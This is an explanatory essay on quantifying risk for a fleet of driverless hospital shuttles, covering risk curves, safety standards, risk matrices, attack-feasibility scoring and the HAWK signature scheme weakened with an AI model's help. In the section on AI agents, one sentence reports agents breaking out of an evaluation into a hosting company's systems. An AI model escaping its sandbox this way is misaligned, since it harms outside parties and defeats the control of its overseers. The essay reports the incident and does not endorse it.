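| A shuttle runs into a bus queue | Once in 20 years | 5 | 0.25 |
| A faulty update disables the brakes of many shuttles | Once in 1,000 years | 50 | 0.05 |

The total is 1.3 serious injuries a year, and the faulty update contributes less than 4 percent of it. Anyone who looks only at the total could ignore the update, although it is the only listed accident that would overwhelm the hospital's own emergency department. The hospital is also unlikely to discover this mistake through experience, because there is a 99 percent chance that no such accident happens in the first ten years.

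Kaplan and Garrick therefore reject the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence, and prefer probability *and* consequence. They plot a *risk curve*, which shows how often to expect damage of at least a given size. For the fleet, accidents that injure at least one person happen 1.051 times a year, those that injure at least five about once in 20 years, and those that injure at least fifty once in 1,000 years. Damage can also have several dimensions, and the curve then becomes a surface. The hospital could count delayed ambulances separately from injuries, without deciding how many delays are as bad as a broken hip.

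In *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety*, Gibson argues for judging risks by their average harm. At the chemical company ICI, where Gibson worked, engineers multiplied the estimated cost of an explosion by its frequency to get an average annual loss. For a given population, an incident that kills one person every 100 years gives the same death rate as one that kills 100 people every 10,000 years. Gibson says that if the first is acceptable, then logically so is the second. Other engineers had proposed stricter limits for accidents with many victims, using factors such as the number of deaths or its logarithm, but Gibson could see no logical reason to choose any of these factors.

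This is a good argument for one pedestrian, who is equally likely to die either way. It is weaker for the hospital, because fifty people injured at once would each get worse treatment than one person injured alone. A defender of averages can count this as extra damage. Gibson does something similar for risks above the acceptable level by adding the cost of public and official reaction, since a major disaster might lead to a ban on the whole activity. But people can only count extra damage they have noticed, and they are more likely to notice it on a curve than in an average.

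An average also leaves out who is at risk. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, objects to judging severity by probability-weighted averages alone because it also matters who imposes a risk, whether those exposed have agreed to it, and who benefits. Hansson's example is a polluting factory whose neighbours bear the whole health risk but receive only a small share of the profits. On the campus, an injury to a visitor who chose to ride and an injury to a patient crossing the road count the same in the total of 1.3.

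### Frequency and belief

The figure of 1 missed pedestrian in 100,000 could be a *frequency*, the share of pedestrians that the software would miss over a very long run of encounters, or it could express the strength of the engineers' belief. Kaplan and Garrick use the word *probability* only for belief, and they use a lottery to give it a scale. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a number no higher than 632, blindfolded, from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. People can therefore assign probabilities to events that have never happened, for which they have no frequencies.

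When Kaplan and Garrick presented a risk curve, someone always asked how confident they were in it. Their answer was to state a probability for each possible frequency. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50 percent chance that the fleet will seriously injure one person a year, a 25 percent chance that the true rate is ten times lower, and a 25 percent chance that it is ten times higher. The expected number is then

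0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 ≈ 3

serious injuries a year. The engineers' best guess is still one, but the expected number is three times as high because the bad possibility outweighs the good one. If they report only the best guess, they hide most of the expected harm.

Engineers can update these probabilities with Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each one by how likely the new evidence would be if that possibility were true. A fleet that injured ten people a year on average would have an injury-free year only about once in 22,000 years. After one such year, the engineers can practically rule out the highest rate, but they have only weak evidence against a rate of one injury a year. The lowest rate now has a probability of about 55 percent and the middle one about 45 percent, and the expected number of injuries a year falls from 3 to about 0.5.

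Kaplan and Garrick apply the same method to scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of a large American study of reactor safety had said they would never trust a list of scenarios because of what might be missing from it. Kaplan and Garrick propose adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency from the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. This is better than leaving the category out, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for very rare events, such an estimate depends mostly on what people believed beforehand. The category also needs a severity, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that for accidents nobody has thought of.

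### From ratings to required rigour

Engineers often have to decide how carefully to design a part before they have figures like these. Safety standards let them rate each hazard in a few broad classes instead, and then convert the ratings into a required level of rigour. In ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, analysts give each hazardous event three ratings. Severity (S1 to S3) is how badly people would be hurt. Exposure (E1 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability (C1 to C3) is how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest. As Krisper explains, the analysts add the three numbers to get an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL):

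| Sum of the ratings | 6 or less | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | QM | A | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management and means that a good manufacturer's ordinary care is enough, while D is the most demanding level. Adding the ratings makes sense because the scales are roughly logarithmic. Each step represents a multiple of the one before, so adding steps is like multiplying the underlying quantities. The ratings correspond to most of the shuttle calculation, but they leave out how likely the malfunction itself is. The level determines how hard the engineers must work to make the malfunction unlikely.

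Krisper says that lowering a borderline rating from D to C halves the development effort, and that the definitions of exposure leave plenty of room for argument. A situation rates E2 if it occurs a few times a year for the great majority of drivers, and E3 if it occurs once a month or more for an average driver. It is unclear where a situation that occurs eight times a year belongs. Analysts may also choose whether to rate exposure by how often a situation occurs or by its share of operating time. A shuttle passes the emergency entrance on every round but spends only a few seconds there, so its exposure is high by the first measure and may be low by the second.

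### Controllability without a driver

Suppose a shuttle's brake controller fails with a pedestrian ahead. A frail patient could die, so the severity is S3, and the shuttle meets pedestrians on nearly every trip, so the exposure is E4. If a driver on board could easily stop the shuttle with a separate handbrake, the controllability might be C1, and the three ratings would add up to 8, which gives level B. Without a driver, a rating better than C3 is hard to justify, and the level rises to D. Controllability in ISO 26262 also includes the reactions of people near the vehicle, but the hospital cannot rely on patients to get out of the way.

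Shah and Ibarra (2025), in *Controllability and Driving Automation*, describe how this affects suppliers of parts unrelated to the automation. A headlamp controller, for example, works and fails the same way whether or not anyone is driving. But analysts who assess it for a driverless vehicle must either assume the worst case, which makes the part more expensive and harder to reuse, or rate the risk by another method and depart from the standard. Shah and Ibarra want a new definition of controllability that covers vehicles with and without drivers, but warn that a careless change could introduce new risks.

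NHTSA, the US road safety agency, avoided the problem in a 2018 analysis of systems that keep a car in the centre of its lane. It kept a driver in the analysis at all five levels of automation it covered, even though some of the vehicles might not have one. It noted that some of the driver's duties might pass to a supervising controller, which would need its own analysis. That seems right, since replacing a driver with software does not remove the assumption that something will intervene. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid instead extend controllability to driving tasks that people and automation share. They tried their model on three driver assistance systems, all of which still have a driver, so the model does not settle what to do about the shuttles.

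As ISO 26262 allows, NHTSA's analysis also excluded perception failures that do not come from an electronic fault. For the shuttles, this leaves out most of the risk in the pedestrian calculation. The brake controller could meet level D while the software still missed 1 pedestrian in 100,000.

### Software and learned components

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic control systems, uses *safety integrity levels* (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a system that runs continuously, SIL 4 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and each level down allows ten times as many. These limits suit hardware because valves and relays wear out more or less at random, and a manufacturer with thousands in use can count the failures.

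Software fails because of design faults rather than wear, and a given fault causes a failure whenever certain conditions occur and at no other time. If a programmer forgot about leap years, all fifty shuttles might fail on 29 February and none of them for the next four years. Engineers can't look up a failure rate for a program, because the rate also depends on how often those conditions occur. Under IEC 61508, they follow prescribed development methods and then treat the remaining design faults as negligible. A SIL for software therefore reflects how carefully people developed it, and nobody has measured the failure rate it implies.

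Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that most software components that learn from data are statistical models and will sometimes give wrong answers even if the programmers made no mistakes. They propose that engineers estimate this error probability and subtract it from the random failures that the SIL allows. The fleet misses 50 pedestrians a year in about 180,000 hours of driving, or one every 3,600 hours. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, so the shuttles would need to miss pedestrians nearly 30 times less often.

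Braband and Schäbe explain where the errors come from with a program that sorts objects into two classes by a single number. For the shuttles, let this number be a score for how much an image looks like a person. Suppose that the scores for an empty road are normally distributed around 0, the scores for people are normally distributed around 6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The shuttle brakes when the score is above a threshold z. The probability of missing a person is then

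Φ(z − 6)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To miss only 1 person in 100,000, the engineers have to set z at about 1.7, and the shuttle will then brake for nothing in about 4 percent of images of an empty road.

In practice, engineers have to estimate the averages from a sample. If people at dusk score 5 on average instead of 6, the shuttle misses 1 in 1,800 of them, about 55 times as many. The estimated error probability is therefore only as good as the match between the sample and the campus. Braband and Schäbe add that a good overall score does not prove that the model is right. They point to four data sets, published by the statistician Francis Anscombe in 1973, that have nearly identical summary statistics but look very different when plotted. A straight line fits one of them well, and the points in another lie on a curve.

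IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe read this as a warning about software that rearranges a control system after a fault, rather than about learned components in general, and the standard's explanation mostly supports this reading. Operating experience is not a practical alternative to analysing the model, because a system would need 300 million hours without a failure to qualify for SIL 4, which would take the fleet nearly 1,700 years. But the analysis is also difficult, and Braband and Schäbe, who demonstrate it on a deliberately simple example, say that it gets harder as models become more flexible.

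General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are even harder to rate. Braband and Schäbe say that the level a speech recognition system needs depends on what people do with its output, and a general-purpose model has many uses. Analysts can still ask Kaplan and Garrick's questions about one use at a time. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of fraud, and a model raises their success rate from 2 to 3 percent. The model then causes ten extra frauds a year, and the analyst can multiply that by the average loss. A test showing that the model can write a convincing letter doesn't measure the number of attempts or either success rate. The number of attempts may also change once people know what the model can do.

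### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a *risk matrix*, a table with classes of frequency along one side and classes of severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, usually shown by a colour from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and sometimes it rates the smaller risk higher than the larger one.

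Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks would arguably be "frequent". The small spills count as negligible, which gives a medium risk, while the large spill counts as marginal or critical, which gives a high risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

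Risk matrices do worst when frequent accidents are mild and rare ones are severe. Suppose an accident counts as frequent if it happens at least once a year, and as severe if it injures at least ten people. An accident that happens in nine years out of ten and injures nine people each time rates low on both scales, although it injures about eight people a year on average. It ranks below an accident that injures one person every year and below one that injures ten people once a decade, although each of these injures an average of only one person a year. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for such risks because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Risks that follow this pattern are quite common, according to the blog Eight to Late (2009).

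Part of this criticism assumes that expected loss is the right measure, which Kaplan and Garrick would dispute. Ten pounds of fuel spilled into a stream at once may do more damage than the same amount released in drips, and it is not a mistake to rank the large spill higher for that reason. But the matrix ranks it higher because of where the class boundaries happen to lie. If the severity boundary were at 11 pounds, the same spill might move down a class.

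Users can avoid some of the problems by choosing a matrix that meets Cox's minimum requirement, called *weak consistency*. Every risk in the top category must be greater than every risk in the bottom one, so a red cell can never share an edge with a green one, because two risks on either side of that edge could be almost equal. The military standard's matrix meets this requirement but still ranks the fuel leaks in the wrong order. JPT, a petroleum engineers' journal, reported on a review of published matrices from the oil industry, most of which had inconsistent colours. Some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow ones.

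Other researchers would keep risk diagrams but change their design. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, report that Duijm recommended logarithmic scales and continuous diagrams, in which each risk is a point rather than an entry in a cell. They see such diagrams as a way to display the results of an analysis, not as a substitute for one. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, keep the matrix for public warnings, but within a framework meant to prevent perverse warnings and let forecasters check their warnings afterwards.

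Most of this debate is about mathematics, and there has been little evidence on how people read a matrix. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people. Participants compared hypothetical flood risks presented either in a matrix or in a short text. The matrix was not always better than the text. One difficulty is that each class of likelihood in the British government's matrix covers probabilities five times as high as the class before, while the labels run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. People understood the matrix better when the labels also rose by a factor of five (1, 5, 25, 125, 625).

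A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind the experiments, reports that people using an ordinary matrix got only 7 of 18 comparisons right. The group also found that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, even when a different choice made more sense, and that highly numerate people were most likely to do this. A highly numerate hospital manager might therefore spend money on moving a risk from yellow to green when the same money would prevent more injuries elsewhere.

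Cox concludes that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. Krisper would rather abandon them. Analysts would instead estimate a range for each input, then run a simulation that draws values from the ranges thousands of times and plots how often losses exceed a given size. The plot is essentially Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve. Krisper's argument is stronger for the shuttles' main hazards, because engineers who can choose between "rare" and "occasional" must already have a rough frequency in mind and lose information by not writing it down. A matrix may still be good enough to sort a list of 200 hazards into those that need a calculation and those that do not.

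Krisper has a similar objection to the risk priority number from FMEA. Analysts calculate it by multiplying three scores, but each score only gives a ranking, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. A rattling door panel with scores of 3, 5 and 4 gets 60, while a brake failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, so the rattle ranks higher even though the brake failure is more severe.

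### How well founded a number is

As with the two shuttle suppliers, equal estimates can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Goerlandt and Reniers distinguish *outcome uncertainty*, about whether an event will happen, from *evidence uncertainty*, about how good the grounds for the estimate are. A probability expresses only outcome uncertainty. To rate evidence uncertainty, Goerlandt and Reniers describe a scheme by Flage and Aven, in which this uncertainty is low only if the assumptions are very reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and people understand the process well enough to predict it accurately. It is high if any one of these conditions clearly fails, for instance because there is no reliable data, and medium in all other cases.

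For the missed pedestrian, the ratings might look like this:

| Estimate | Evidence | Evidence uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 encounters a year | A year of complete shuttle logs | Low |
| 1 in 100,000 missed | Many tests, but nobody can explain the software's mistakes | High |
| 0.1 cannot step clear | Studies of healthy adults | High |
| 0.2 seriously injured | Records of similar collisions, with few old people | Medium |

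The two weakest estimates are also the two that could make the answer ten times too low. A manager who sees only "one serious injury a year" would not know this, and might reject an extra precaution that the uncertainty would justify.

The ratings depend on the exact wording of the scheme. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that in one later version, uncertainty counts as high only if all the conditions for a high rating are met. Under that version, the uncertainty about the software's miss rate would drop to medium, because the engineers have plenty of test data even though they do not understand the mistakes. In another version, one condition is enough for either a high or a low rating, so the same estimate could qualify for both. The hospital should therefore record the reasons for each rating along with the rating.

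Analysts can also show uncertainty in a diagram, for example by drawing a 90 percent *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the actual damage nine times out of ten if the accident happens. The bus-queue accident might injure five people on average, with an interval from one to twelve. Duijm draws a box around each risk to show uncertainty about both frequency and damage, but Goerlandt and Reniers could not tell exactly what the edges of the boxes represent. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, asked healthcare professionals to rate the same scenarios with an ordinary matrix and with a version that let them mark a range. The answers differed systematically, especially for probabilities. The study shows that the format affects people's judgement, but not which format is more accurate.

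Better records would not help much with some harms. Hansson imagines three chemicals that each give cancer to 5 in every 1,000 people exposed. The first causes a cancer that hardly anyone else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, which statisticians can detect, though nobody can identify the victims. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 percent.

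Delays to ambulances could be like the third chemical. Suppose ambulances bring 1,000 critically ill patients to the hospital each year and 100 of them die. Chance alone would often move that number up or down by ten. If shuttles blocking the road caused five more deaths a year, nobody would notice them in the hospital's statistics, although they would be worse than the one serious injury a year from missed pedestrians. To estimate these deaths, the engineers would have to time the delays and find out from medical research how much each minute affects survival.

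## Assessing deliberate attacks on networked systems

Shuttles can hold up an ambulance by accident, but somebody could also make them do it on purpose. Suppose the control centre can order all fifty shuttles to make an emergency stop, for example in a fire, and an attacker finds a way to send the same order. The hospital would like to list this attack and its frequency next to the missed pedestrian. Engineers cannot get that frequency by counting past cases, as they might for worn parts, because attackers choose what to do.

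### One command, fifty shuttles

Shuttles sometimes stop unnecessarily even when no one is attacking them. If each of the fifty shuttles does so once in 1,000 hours, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stop in the same given minute is about 1 in 10²³⁹, but an attacker could stop them all with one message.

Attackers also choose when to attack. Say each shuttle spends 2 percent of its time in places where stopping would block the emergency entrance. If all 50 shuttles stop at a random moment, the chance that at least one blocks the entrance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. An attacker who can see the entrance can wait until a shuttle is in front of it, which raises the chance to nearly 100 percent.

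An attacker can also cause the same failure repeatedly. Peter Ladkin's *The Notion of Security Risk* gives the example of a programmable residual-current device, which cuts off the electricity when current leaks, for instance through a person. Experience might show that the device malfunctions once a year, and engineers might accept the risk on that basis. An intruder who can reprogram it could make it fail again the day after each repair, rather than once a year. The intruder could also disable the protection while leaving the power on.

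Attackers look for the easiest way in, which is often not the part that engineers worked hardest to protect. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven involved a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the component, and only four involved an attack on a cryptographic calculation. The ten studies are not a random sample of what criminals do, but they suggest that strong cryptography is not much use if these other mechanisms are left unprotected.

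Precautions therefore work differently against attackers than against accidental failures. If mud causes half of a scanner's failures, a lens wiper can nearly halve the failures. But if half of all attackers use stolen passwords, better passwords will not halve the attacks, because some of those attackers will switch to another method.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety against deliberate attacks than against accidental failures, because the chance of an attack can change suddenly when somebody publishes a new method or the operator dismisses an angry technician. Five years without a false command would mostly show that nobody had both the motive and the knowledge to send one.

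### Threat analysis for vehicles

Carmakers assess attacks by a method set out in ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the standard known as ISO/SAE 21434. A United Nations regulation makes a risk assessment of this kind a condition of approval for new types of vehicle. For the false stop command, the main steps might look like this:

| Step | What analysts look for | Example |
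|---|---|---|
| Asset | Something of value that needs protecting | The stop command, which has to be genuine |
| Damage scenario | A bad consequence for a road user | The fleet stops and an ambulance cannot get past |
| Threat scenario | What could compromise the asset and cause the damage | Somebody forges the command |
| Attack path | The deliberate actions that would achieve this | Using a stolen login, or copying a secret key from a spare part |
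| Impact | How bad the damage would be, from negligible to severe | Major, the second-highest level |
| Feasibility | How easy the attack would be, from very low to high | Depends on the path |

The analysts combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and then decide how to treat the risk. They can avoid it by removing the fleet-wide command, reduce it by making the command harder to forge, share it with an insurer or another company, or retain it.

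The definitions affect whose harm counts. ISO/SAE defines a road user as a person who uses a road, such as a passenger or pedestrian. This includes a patient inside the delayed ambulance but not a ward patient whose doctor is stuck in a shuttle. Breier and Hou point out that organisations may add their own impact categories, and a hospital would have good reason to do so.

### Feasibility instead of probability

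ISO/SAE 21434 rates the risk of an attack by its impact and feasibility rather than by severity and probability. Engineers can investigate how much time, skill and equipment an attack needs, but they have no comparable way to find out whether anyone will be motivated to try it. A high feasibility rating therefore means that an attack would be easy to carry out, not that it is likely.

The standard leaves the method of rating open and gives three examples. In the most detailed one, analysts score five factors, with more points for a harder attack. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Here are invented scores for the two attack paths, each before and after a change:

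| Factor | Stolen login | Stolen login, after new controls | Key from a spare part | Key from a spare part, after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Inside knowledge | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 21 | 27 | 8 |
| Feasibility | High | Low | Very low | High |

When several paths lead to the same threat, analysts can use the highest feasibility rating, since an attacker can take the easiest path. At first the stolen login is the easiest path, and the risk value is 4. The operator then tightens access to the control centre, which reduces the feasibility to low and the risk value to 2. A year later, somebody publishes a way of copying the key, and the risk value returns to 4 even though the shuttles have not changed.

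Breier and Hou found similar jumps when they scored real attack techniques. One technique could receive any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker was assumed to be and what they already knew. An attack scores 10 points for opportunity if a stranger has to remove a part from a vehicle unnoticed, but none if the attacker buys the same part second-hand. For a major impact, the technique's risk value ranged from 1 to 4.

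The other two methods are more stable but worse for a fleet. One looks only at where the attacker has to be, and rates every attack that needs physical access as very low. The other multiplies four scores:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the access the attacker needs, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges required, and U for whether a user has to act. For physical access V is 0.20, and the other three scores multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Any result up to 1.05 counts as very low, so a key behind an unlocked service port gets the same rating as a key inside a well-tested security chip. If all fifty shuttles share that key, an attacker who opens one spare part may be able to command the whole fleet remotely.

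Breier and Hou would assume that a component cannot resist such attacks until there is evidence that it can. In effect, analysts would score the spare-part path as if the method had already been published, so it would rate high from the start. Suppliers would have to do more testing, but this seems right for shuttles that will be in service for years, because somebody may well publish the method in that time.

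### Zones and conduits

An attacker using the stolen login would go through the control centre, which ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't cover. Analysts can consider systems outside the vehicle, but the standard sets no requirements for those systems. According to *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (Krzeszewski, 2025), the next edition will not change this and will refer readers to other standards for external systems. Krzeszewski, who helps lead the working group, expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

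For the control centre, the hospital could use IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems. Engineers following it first decide what belongs to the system, then divide it into *zones*, which IEC describes as groups of assets based on risk. A *conduit* is a group of communication channels that connects zones and has common security requirements. The engineers assess the risk of each zone and conduit, set a target security level for each, and write down the resulting requirements.

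On the campus, the shuttles' driving computers might form one zone, the control centre another, and the passengers' Wi-Fi a third. The mobile link that carries the stop command would be a conduit with a high target level. The Wi-Fi could have a low one, provided nothing connects it to the driving computers. While mapping the zones and conduits, the engineers may also discover unexpected connections, such as a link between the hospital's office network and the control centre that was added to show shuttle times on a lobby screen.

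Smaller zones limit how far an attack can spread. If the shuttles were divided into five groups of ten with separate keys, an attacker with one stolen key could stop only ten. For an attack at a random moment, the chance of blocking the emergency entrance would fall from 64 to 18 percent. Smaller zones help less against an attacker who waits until a shuttle is at the entrance, because one stopped shuttle is enough to block it.

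### Whether "risk" is the right word

The American edition of the IEC 62443 part on risk assessment, published by the automation engineers' society ISA (2020), opens by stating that there is no simple recipe because "security is a matter of risk management". It lists the likelihood of threats among the factors that determine an organisation's risk. Ladkin thinks this kind of language is a mistake. His immediate target was a 2017 draft of an IEC guide to security in standards, which relied on the usual safety definition of risk.

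Ladkin's argument follows a weakness through five levels:

1. Nobody knows about it.
2. Somebody knows about it, but not how to exploit it.
3. A working exploit exists.
4. There is also a way to get the exploit into the system.
5. The exploit is in place and only has to run.

Events at the higher levels depend largely on people's motives and opportunities, which can change while the engineering stays the same. Ladkin asks how an engineer could estimate the probability that an attacker has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to break something. Instead of a probability, Ladkin would report the level a weakness has reached, the severity of the harm, whether the attack modifies the system, and whether it needs a person to set it off. Ladkin calls this a *possibilistic* idea of risk. Some attacks never need the last two levels. A shuttle that stops on a forged command is working as designed,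 so the attacker doesn't need to install anything, and level 3 is the top of the scale for this attack.

Van den Berg (2026), in *Risk and uncertainty in the digital ecosystem*, takes a less absolute view, placing uncertain events on a scale with commuting times on the underground near one end and death by falling coconut at the other. An event is harder to calculate if it depends on many variables, has little good data, is hard to simulate, or depends on what people intend. Most attacks have all four of these features. Companies also share little information about attacks, partly because they fear for their reputations.

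The best argument for putting numbers on attacks is that numbers let an organisation with limited money compare risks and decide what to deal with first. Van den Berg accepts this argument. Spam shows that numbers can be useful even when people act on purpose. Email providers collected a huge volume of unwanted messages, the senders changed their methods too slowly to stay ahead, and spam became predictable enough to filter. Human intention alone therefore does not make probabilities useless, although Ladkin's argument seems to imply that it does. But the hospital cannot estimate attacks on its fleet in the same way, because it will never have millions of them to learn from.

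Supporters of quantifying attack risk can also reply that probability, in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, is strength of belief, so analysts can be more confident of one attack than of another without a long record of past attacks. A critic might answer that such figures are unlikely to be accurate and, more seriously, that they change when the defender acts on them. If the operator publishes a list of its best-protected routes, an attacker will avoid them. A belief about an attack holds only for a particular set of precautions, so analysts have to revise it with each new precaution.

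Van den Berg probably sets the limits of risk management too narrowly. The article lists earthquakes among the events for which risk management has limited value, but it also credits risk management with tall buildings tested against simulated tremors. Engineers can decide how strong a building should be without knowing when the next earthquake will come. Van den Berg still wants to keep risk management and add to it by preparing for incidents that nobody predicted and designing products with fewer weaknesses.

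A third position is more sceptical of scores and risk assessments. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) argues that they help to produce what people regard as a threat, and that they serve some people's needs better than others'. The ward patient who is not a road user is a small example. Aanonsen also interviewed people involved with Norway's national warning system, which looks for unusual network traffic, and found that its automatic alerts created new uncertainties that people had to interpret. But Aanonsen goes too far in denying that cybersecurity is a response to objective dangers. Some weaknesses exist before anyone scores them, and mathematics provides a very clear example.

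### HAWK

A shuttle can reject forged commands if the control centre signs each genuine one. A *digital signature* is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Future quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so NIST, the US standards institute, has been looking for replacements. One candidate, HAWK, was designed by an international team that included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) that HAWK was one of the nine.

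Less than eleven weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that roughly halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and breaking a scheme with n bits of strength takes about 2ⁿ steps. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to find the secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

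The HAWK scheme hides a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry of that lattice could halve the scheme's security, but nobody had found a symmetry that worked. Two of the AI agents looked into the idea that eventually led to one, which the first dismissed as infeasible and the second made work.

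According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent thinks in hindsight that only one modest step was missing, and a human reached similar results later the same week. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. They say that it was not completely broken but that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete.

HAWK's weakness went from about level 2 to level 3 on Ladkin's scale, although the scheme itself had not changed. An analyst who rated the attack's feasibility as very low in May would have followed the best available evidence. But the 2025 result was a warning, because security then depended on nobody finding one particular thing. Reviewers could reasonably have given that more weight than the number of years the scheme had survived.

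Review is still useful. It is meant to find weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Anthropic also used the model to attack AES, a cipher that NIST adopted in 2001 and that protects much internet traffic. The model sped up the best attacks on a weakened version, which has 7 of the usual 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. Those attacks remained impractical, and the full cipher was unaffected. The hospital has better reason to trust AES than it had to trust HAWK, but in both cases it is trusting that nobody has found a better attack yet.

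### What AI agents change

AI agents make skilled work cheaper and faster, which affects two of the five feasibility factors, time and expertise. If an agent lets a moderately skilled attacker do in a week what would have taken an expert six months, the combined score for those factors falls from 23 to 4. That alone can move an attack from low to high feasibility. Analysts should review any ratings they based on human working speeds.

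In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* commented that the agents' speed and autonomy were new, but their techniques were not. If that is right, the familiar defences still matter, but the people running them have less time to react.

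Defenders can use the same tools. Van den Berg expects AI to find many more weaknesses before products go on sale, at a fraction of the cost. A defender has to find every weakness, while an attacker needs only one, but the shuttles' manufacturer can start searching years before an attacker sees the software. The manufacturer also has to fix the weaknesses it finds, and Anthropic reports that AI models already discover so many bugs that people struggle to check and repair them all. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to confirm it.

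### When safety and security conflict

Every software update weakens the safety evidence, because engineers collected that evidence on the old version. Security engineers want to install a patch before anyone exploits the flaw, but safety engineers want to test it first, and an assessor may have to approve the new version. If researchers report a serious flaw every 30 days and each patch takes 90 days to test and approve, the fleet will always have about three known, unpatched flaws.

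Suppose somebody publishes a working method for forging the stop command, and a patch is available. The engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that the patch contains a fault that would seriously injure someone once every 100,000 kilometres. Testing would reveal the fault, but would take 90 days. The fleet drives 450,000 kilometres in that time, so installing the patch immediately adds an expected 0.045 serious injuries, even if nobody notices the fault. If an attack would seriously injure three people on average, waiting is worse if the chance of an attack in those 90 days exceeds 1.5 percent.

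This is a partial answer to Ladkin. Once the method is public, the engineers may not know whether the chance of an attack is 5 percent or 50 percent, but they can probably agree that it is above 1.5 percent. Before anyone knew about the flaw, they might have agreed that it was below 1.5 percent. The hospital could also switch off the fleet-wide stop command while the tests continue, but its staff could not then use it in a fire.

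Safety features do not necessarily help with security. Some car computers run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results, which catches random errors. Breier and Hou cite research showing that attackers can defeat such chips, even those certified to the highest level of ISO 26262, by causing errors deliberately.

The stop command has to satisfy both safety engineers, who want it to work immediately for anyone who sees a danger, and security engineers, who want to know who is sending it. If the identity check takes two seconds, a shuttle moving at 5 metres per second travels another 10 metres before it starts to brake. If the check fails because a key has expired, the shuttle must either ignore what may be a real emergency or obey what may be an attacker. The hospital can avoid part of this dilemma by putting a stop button on the outside of each shuttle. The button needs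 no identity check, because anyone who misuses it stops only one shuttle.

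## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

If the engineers change nothing, the fifty shuttles will seriously injure about one pedestrian a year, or 1.3 people a year counting the bus-queue accident and the faulty update. The hospital still has to decide whether that is too many. Regulators and engineers mostly use four criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | Would another precaution cost grossly more than it is worth? | British workplace law |
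| At least as good as existing systems | Is the new system, taken as a whole, as safe as comparable ones? | French railways |
| Fixed individual risk | Does anyone face more than a set chance of harm in a year? | Nuclear and chemical plants |
| Less harm than the human activity | Does the machine hurt fewer people than the people it replaces? | Driverless vehicles |

### Cost, precedent and fixed limits

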